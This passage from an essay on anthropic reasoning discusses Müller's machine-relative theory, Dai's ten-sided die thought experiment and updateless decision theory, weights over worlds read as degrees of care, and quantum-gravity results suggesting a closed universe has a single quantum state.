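Müller accepts that no universal machine is privileged and counts a result as a prediction only if it holds on every such machine. In his theory, nature doesn't determine even the exact probabilities of outcomes, whereas in quantum theory it determines those probabilities and in Newtonian mechanics it determines the outcomes themselves. One advantage is that computable relabellings, such as swapping 0 and 1, leave the set of allowed priors unchanged.

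The drawback is that the theory makes almost no definite predictions about a particular moment. For any given state x, the next bit is almost certain to be 0 under one universal machine and almost certain to be 1 under another. Müller requires the machine to stay fixed as new bits arrive, so the long-run theorems still hold. But Bob and the patient waiting for the scan want to know about the next minute, and without a restriction to reasonable machines, the theory doesn't determine what either of them should expect.

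### Dai's ten-sided die

Dai gave up UDASSA because of a problem with decisions. In a thought experiment reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, a mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer and rolls a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, the scientist makes 90 more copies of you. You then guess whether the die landed on 0, and your family gets financial support if you are right. The copies are identical, so they all give the same answer.

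If each of the ten results happens in its own universe, 91 of the 100 copies are in the universe where the result is 0. If every copy gets equal weight, the probability of 0 is 0.91, which seems to favour guessing "yes". Dai would guess "no", because then the family gets support in nine universes instead of one.

Readers' comments on the post weaken the example. You can accept 0.91 and still guess "no", because the family gets support once per universe, not once per copy. UDASSA also may not give 0.91, because specifying one of the copies takes extra bits, which could leave the probability of 0 at 0.1.

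Changing the prize reverses the best answer. If each copy that guesses correctly gets a biscuit, and you care only about the total number, guessing "yes" yields 0.1 × 91 = 9.1 biscuits on average, and guessing "no" yields 0.9. The number of copies matters here because you care about the total, and you can do the calculation without deciding how likely you are to be in either kind of universe.

In updateless decision theory, which Dai adopted instead, the agent chooses a policy in advance and its weights on worlds stay fixed, as in infra-Bayesian physicalism. Rice's page *UDASSA* says the theory does not give probabilities, because a decision also requires a bet and a set of preferences.

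### Weights as degrees of care

A proposal with fixed weights still needs a way to set them. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, doubts that an objective measure exists. The universal distribution needs a privileged machine, and it leaves out everything in mathematics that no program can compute. Dai tried weighting sets by the length of their definitions in a formal set theory. But someone has to choose the set theory, and some conceivable things may not be sets, such as a device that decides the truth of every statement about sets.

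Dai then argues that an objective measure is unnecessary. If the agent doesn't treat itself as a random sample of observers, the weights can express how much it cares about what happens in each world, and different agents can have different weights.

A more radical version of this view denies that any world is more real or more probable than another. An agent that simply cares more about simple worlds can still make the same choices as one that believes in a simplicity prior. Write the value of an action a as

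$$V(a)=\sum_w P(w)\,C(w)\,u(a,w)$$

where P(w) is the probability of world w, C(w) is how much the agent cares about it, and u(a, w) is how well the action turns out there. Only the product of P and C affects the choice. A world with probability 0.8 and care 1 counts exactly as much as a world with probability 0.2 and care 4. We can therefore drop P and put the whole weight into C.

Critics find this weighting unfair to people in complicated worlds. If one world's description is 20 bits longer than another's, its inhabitants matter about a million times less. Defenders reply that infinitely many worlds have no natural sizes to compare, so there is no neutral standard of equal treatment. They add that a universal machine fed fair coin flips produces simple worlds more often. The coin-flip argument depends on the choice of machine, and under this proposal that choice also determines how much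 the suffering in each world counts.

Another objection is that a gambler could win the lottery by caring only about worlds where their ticket wins. But this change in preferences wouldn't change what happens in any world. It would only lead the gambler to neglect the worlds where the ticket loses, and someone who currently cares about those worlds has good reason to avoid that.

### Can degrees of care be mistaken?

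Evidence still affects an agent's choices if the weights measure how much the agent cares about each world because, as in infra-Bayesian physicalism, what the agent does after seeing a black frame matters only in worlds where it sees one. If the worlds are deterministic, the weights of those worlds are in the same ratios that Bayes' rule would give.

The difference appears when an agent does badly. Suppose two agents have seen a coin land heads a thousand times. One cares mostly about simple worlds and bets on heads. The other cares mostly about worlds in which the coin switches to tails after exactly a thousand tosses, and bets on tails. The coin lands heads again, so the second agent loses its bet.

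A Bayesian with the second agent's weights would have to admit that the actual world had seemed very improbable. If the weights only measure how much the agent cares about each world, the second agent made the best choice for the worlds it cared about most, and the actual world is not one of them. It may bet on heads next time, because its remaining weights now favour different worlds, but it has no reason to think that the original weights were wrong.

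Subjective Bayesians share part of this problem, since they accept that people can rationally start with different priors. But they can still hold that one world is actual and that some priors gave it very little weight. If all worlds are equally real, there is no single actual world to compare priors against. Treating weights as preferences is fairly easy to accept for worlds that no observation could distinguish, where the choice of description language already determined their relative weights, but much harder to accept when predicting whether the next toss will land heads.

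Fixed weights can also leave an agent permanently unable to consider some possibilities. Dai worried that an AI programmed with UDASSA would never accept that uncomputable phenomena exist, whatever evidence it saw. Bruno Marchal replied that even Peano arithmetic, a simple formal theory of the whole numbers, is enough to understand that such phenomena must exist. But proving that something uncomputable exists in mathematics is different from giving weight to a world that contains it. An agent that cares only about computable worlds would be just as unable to take uncomputable phenomena into account.

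### A universe with one quantum state

Müller and Dai chose to do without an objective measure over worlds. Recent work on quantum gravity suggests that in some universes there may be almost nothing for such a measure to cover. *Quantum mechanics and observers for gravity in a closed universe* (Harlow, Usatyuk and Zhao, 2025) reviews evidence that a closed universe, whose space is finite and has no edge, has a one-dimensional state space. In quantum theory, the dimension of a system's state space is the largest number of states that a measurement can perfectly distinguish. A qubit has two, and one would expect a universe full of galaxies to have an enormous number.

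One argument starts with a table M of the overlaps between supposedly different states. The states are all the same, apart from a scale factor, exactly when

$$(\mathrm{Tr}\,M)^n=\mathrm{Tr}(M^n)\quad\text{for every whole number }n\ge 1$$

where Tr adds up the entries on the diagonal. For two perfectly distinguishable states, M has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so with n = 2 the left side is 4 and the right side is 2. If both states are really the same one, every entry is 1 and both sides are 4. Physicists can estimate the two sides with the gravitational path integral, which sums over possible shapes of spacetime, and they come out equal.

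Another argument uses a particular theory and avoids the averaging involved in the path integral. In that theory, the overlap of any two states is the product of a number that depends only on the first state and a number that depends only on the second, which again means that all the states are multiples of a single state.

Chen's many-worlds theory also has a single initial quantum state, but that state belongs to a huge space and has many branches. A state in a one-dimensional space can't record whether the universe contains galaxies or is empty.

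To recover ordinary physics, Harlow and colleagues treat one system inside the universe as the observer. This system becomes entangled with its surroundings by interacting with them. Their rule copies the observer into an auxiliary system outside the universe before translating the approximate description of the universe into the fundamental one. The resulting state space has dimension roughly e^S, where S is the observer's number of degrees of freedom. The errors shrink exponentially as S grows and are around e^(−10^24) for a human. Harlow and colleagues interpret the single state as a sign that a closed universe can have no external observer.

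If a closed universe has only one possible fundamental quantum state, a prior over its states must assign that state probability 1. A prior could still assign different probabilities to different laws, but a hypothesis consisting of laws and a state would predict none of our observations until someone added an observer.

The observer in these calculations is a physical system with many degrees of freedom. It need not be conscious or run a particular program, so the result doesn't show that minds or experiences are basic. Harlow and colleagues note that essentially the same mathematics appears in work in which a closed universe, or a black hole inside it, is entangled with an external system. The result therefore supports centred hypotheses, which specify physics together with a system inside it, more than it supports Müller's theory.

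The physics is also unsettled. Nobody knows whether our universe is closed. *It from Bit* (2026) finds that quantum mechanics appears only for observers inside the universe, but it relies on a simple one-dimensional model. It warns that the path integral may not be well defined in higher dimensions and calls this perhaps the weakest point of the approach. *The Observer Paradigm in Semiclassical Gravity* (2026) describes a lively dispute over how to include the observer and objects that the limit set by the observer's entropy seems ad hoc. Nomura and Ugajin instead get predictions from the single state by conditioning on what an observer has measured.

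*Closed Universe, Quantum Entanglement and Observers* (2026) presents a model in which an observer emerges from features of the quantum state, such as entanglement, so physicists may not have to add one separately. If this worked in a realistic universe, the physics would determine which systems count as observers, but a hypothesis would still have to specify which one is you.
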